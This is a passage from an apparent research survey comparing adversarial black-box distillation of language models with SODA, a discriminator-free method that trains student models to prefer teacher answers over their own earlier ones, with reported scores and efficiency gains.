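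The form of the discriminator's loss mattered more here than in the image experiments. When Chi and colleagues replaced the paired comparison with the original GAN's classification loss, the smallest Qwen student's chat score fell from 48.9 to 47.9, losing most of its gain over maximum likelihood, which scored 47.5. According to *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026), the main difficulty is now converting the discriminator's scores into a training signal for the student.

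Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, removed the discriminator. They collected one answer per prompt from the untrained student, gave the student brief maximum likelihood training, and then trained it to prefer the teacher's answers to its earlier ones, using a paired loss of the same form as SPIN's. Across four students and four tests, the resulting students matched or beat those trained with the best competing methods, including the adversarial one, in 15 of 16 cases. Training was ten times as fast as with the adversarial method and used 27% less memory.

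A fixed set of old answers worked where a frozen discriminator had failed, probably because the student could not exploit those answers. A student trained by reinforcement learning keeps generating new text and shifts towards whatever the discriminator overrates. In Chen and colleagues' method, the student generates nothing during training and only adjusts the probabilities of existing answers. For this task, most of the benefit of the adversarial objective seems to come from giving the student examples of its own mistakes, which does not require a discriminator that keeps learning.
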